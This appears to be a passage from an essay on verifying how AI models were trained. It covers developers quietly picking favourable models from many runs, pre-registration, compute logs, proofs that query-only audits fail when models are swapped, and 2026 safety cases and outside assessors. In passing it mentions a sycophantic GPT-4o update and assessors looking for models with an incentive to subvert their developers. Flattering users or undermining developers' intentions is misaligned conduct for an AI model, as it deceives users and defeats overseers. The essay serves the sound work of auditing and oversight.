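Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied developers who choose, from many equally accurate models, the one whose answers suit them. They contrast this with editing a model's weights after training, which an auditor who has the data and code can discover because the code produces the unedited model. But if the developer picked the model from many ordinary runs, retraining reproduces it exactly, so the same auditor would find nothing wrong. They also describe proofs of training as certifying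 only that a computation is possible.

Their analysis assumes that developers are willing to describe a self-serving choice vaguely as "model search" but avoid outright lies, because the penalties for fabricated evidence can be severe. That seems realistic for a company that takes legal advice. An auditor should therefore ask precise questions, since a developer who would leave out the other 71 runs might not be willing to deny that they exist.

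Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which is common in clinical trials. Before starting the search, the developer records the configurations to try and the rule for choosing between them. For the 72 runs, the plan might list the 36 configurations and two seeds, and state that the model with the lowest validation loss will be released. If the developer keeps the final weights of every run, the auditor can recompute all 72 losses and check that the released model has the lowest. This takes little compute because it involves no training. The auditor can then use the re-execution budget for segments from all the runs, including those that weren't selected, in case the developer trained some of them badly to make the released model look better.

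A developer who discovers a bug halfway through a long project should be able to change the plan. Marin's public discussion pages show one way to do this, by recording the reason for a change when it is made. A plan with dated amendments is still much better evidence than an explanation written after the results are known.

It is also hard to prove that a developer did not use something. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses training logs to argue that "unlearning" (removing an example's influence from a model) is not always well defined. An auditor should be similarly careful with a claim that a model never trained on certain test questions, even if the training log doesn't list them.

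A training run can be verified and still produce a bad model. If an auditor had rerun the training for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, they would have got the same sycophantic model.

### Recording all use of computing power

A developer could still leave runs out of the search record, or finish the search before registering the plan. A log of every job run on the developer's processors would make both harder to hide. For each job, it would record the processors used, the start and end times, and a hash of the code and configuration. The auditor would try to match every job to a run in the search record.

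Suppose a developer reports 72 runs of 500 processor-hours each, or 36,000 hours, but the log shows 60,000 hours for the project. The unexplained 24,000 hours would be enough for another 48 runs. They may have an innocent explanation, such as debugging or tests of the finished models, but the auditor now knows to ask about them.

A single total would be much less useful. If a company uses 10 million processor-hours a year and the total is accurate to 1%, it could be off by 100,000 hours, enough for 200 runs of this size. Small proxy models are even easier to overlook, although they may have determined the settings of the released model. Epoch AI's spending estimates suggest that most of the log at a large company would cover work other than the final run.

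The log would also have to come from a source that the training team doesn't control, such as the data centre or the chips. It wouldn't cover processors that the developer rented elsewhere unless their provider also kept a log. It would show that a job ran, but not why the developer discarded the result.

### Why queries alone are not enough

An auditor who gets none of this material can still query the model. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that, for very flexible models, a clever choice of questions cannot make up for the lack of access if the developer is free to change the model afterwards.

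They consider a model that gives yes-or-no answers about a finite list of people who belong to one of two groups. The auditor knows everyone's group and wants to measure the gap between the groups' rates of "yes". After the audit, the developer may replace the model with any other that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. (If those answers changed, the auditor could notice by asking again.) If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the range of gaps that remain possible has width

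$$2-(s_1+s_0)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about.

For example, an auditor might test a loan model on 10% of the applicants in each of two groups, 30 out of 300 and 70 out of 700. The model approves half of each sample, so it looks fair. But the replacement model could approve everyone else in the smaller group and nobody else in the larger one, which would make the approval rates 285/300, or 95%, and 35/700, or 5%. It could also do the reverse. The gap in approval rates can therefore lie anywhere between −0.9 and +0.9, a width of 1.8, as the formula predicts. To reduce the width to 0.1, the auditor would have to test the model on 95% of each group.

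The formula depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asks about, not on which people they are or what the model answers. Therefore, no strategy for choosing questions beats a random sample of the same size.

The result depends on the developer changing the model. If the model doesn't change, an ordinary random sample works well. In this example, the estimated gap would usually be within about 20 points of the true one, and a larger sample would narrow that margin. But changes during an audit are a real problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook in which the algorithm changed without notice.

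The model's flexibility also matters. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that stores a limited number of answers and outputs "no" for everyone else. If it can store only 100 answers and has output "no" for all 100 of the auditor's questions, the width falls from 1.8 to 0.48.

One experiment tested 500 combinations of model type and hyperparameters on three datasets, covering students' exam results, reoffending and income. The auditor always queried a random 10% of the people. The possible change in the gap grew with the model's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary answers. Linear models allowed little change on the two larger datasets, whatever their hyperparameters. On the income data, tree-based models could fit any answers. Hyperparameters such as the depth of a decision tree therefore affect both how the model behaves and how easily a developer could evade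 an audit.

The theorem doesn't directly cover a chatbot that writes free text, though such a flexible model is unlikely to be easier to audit. The practical way to keep the developer from switching models is to have it give the auditor a hash of the weights before the audit. Someone later compares that hash with the hash of the weights in use. This comparison requires access to the developer's servers, which a query interface doesn't provide.

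### Graded assurance and safety cases

Two proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more of this evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow, while the highest requires continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal covers the whole organisation and calls for deep, secure and timely access to information. An audit that accepts the developer's account of training should presumably rank well below one that repeats segments of it and compares the search record with a compute log.

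The other proposal is to require a safety case for training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases, a practice from safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea before deployment, calling for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the highly scored attempts more likely. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

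Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the guidelines in detail. The main requirements that concern training are:

- The safety case covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring, and includes both automated and manual review of the training data.
- Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
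- Senior leaders in research and safety review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- Auditors get enough access to check that the case is valid.
- After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with changes, and OpenAI publishes the findings.

OpenAI also recommends keeping records of what its agents do where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* explains that this is meant to help investigate incidents. The records would also help with re-execution. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word of an attempt and then everything after it. So an auditor can't expect to generate the same attempts again, but could replay the weight updates from the stored attempts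 and their scores.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining. Neither news report mentions a record of discarded configurations. A safety case could therefore be thorough about the run that OpenAI wants to continue without explaining how OpenAI chose that run's settings.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. That month OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can access checkpoints, source code, training data and the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

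That is most of the material that re-execution requires, but the assessors have other tasks. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. METR will use the checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to look for misaligned behaviour in it. Apollo's work in particular depends on the training records being accurate.

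In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He objects that the projects are short, that OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to, and that none of the projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. The last objection matters most here because verifying a training log is that kind of check. Apollo's terms do give it some protection, since OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports but can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

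Nearly all of this is voluntary. Nobody has to adopt the assurance levels, and OpenAI can revise its guidelines or decline to renew the agreements. It presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. The EU's documentation duties are binding, but they require developers to explain their design choices, not to make a run repeatable by someone else. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Unless such a law covers training records, a private auditor who wants to repeat part of a run will usually need the developer's permission.
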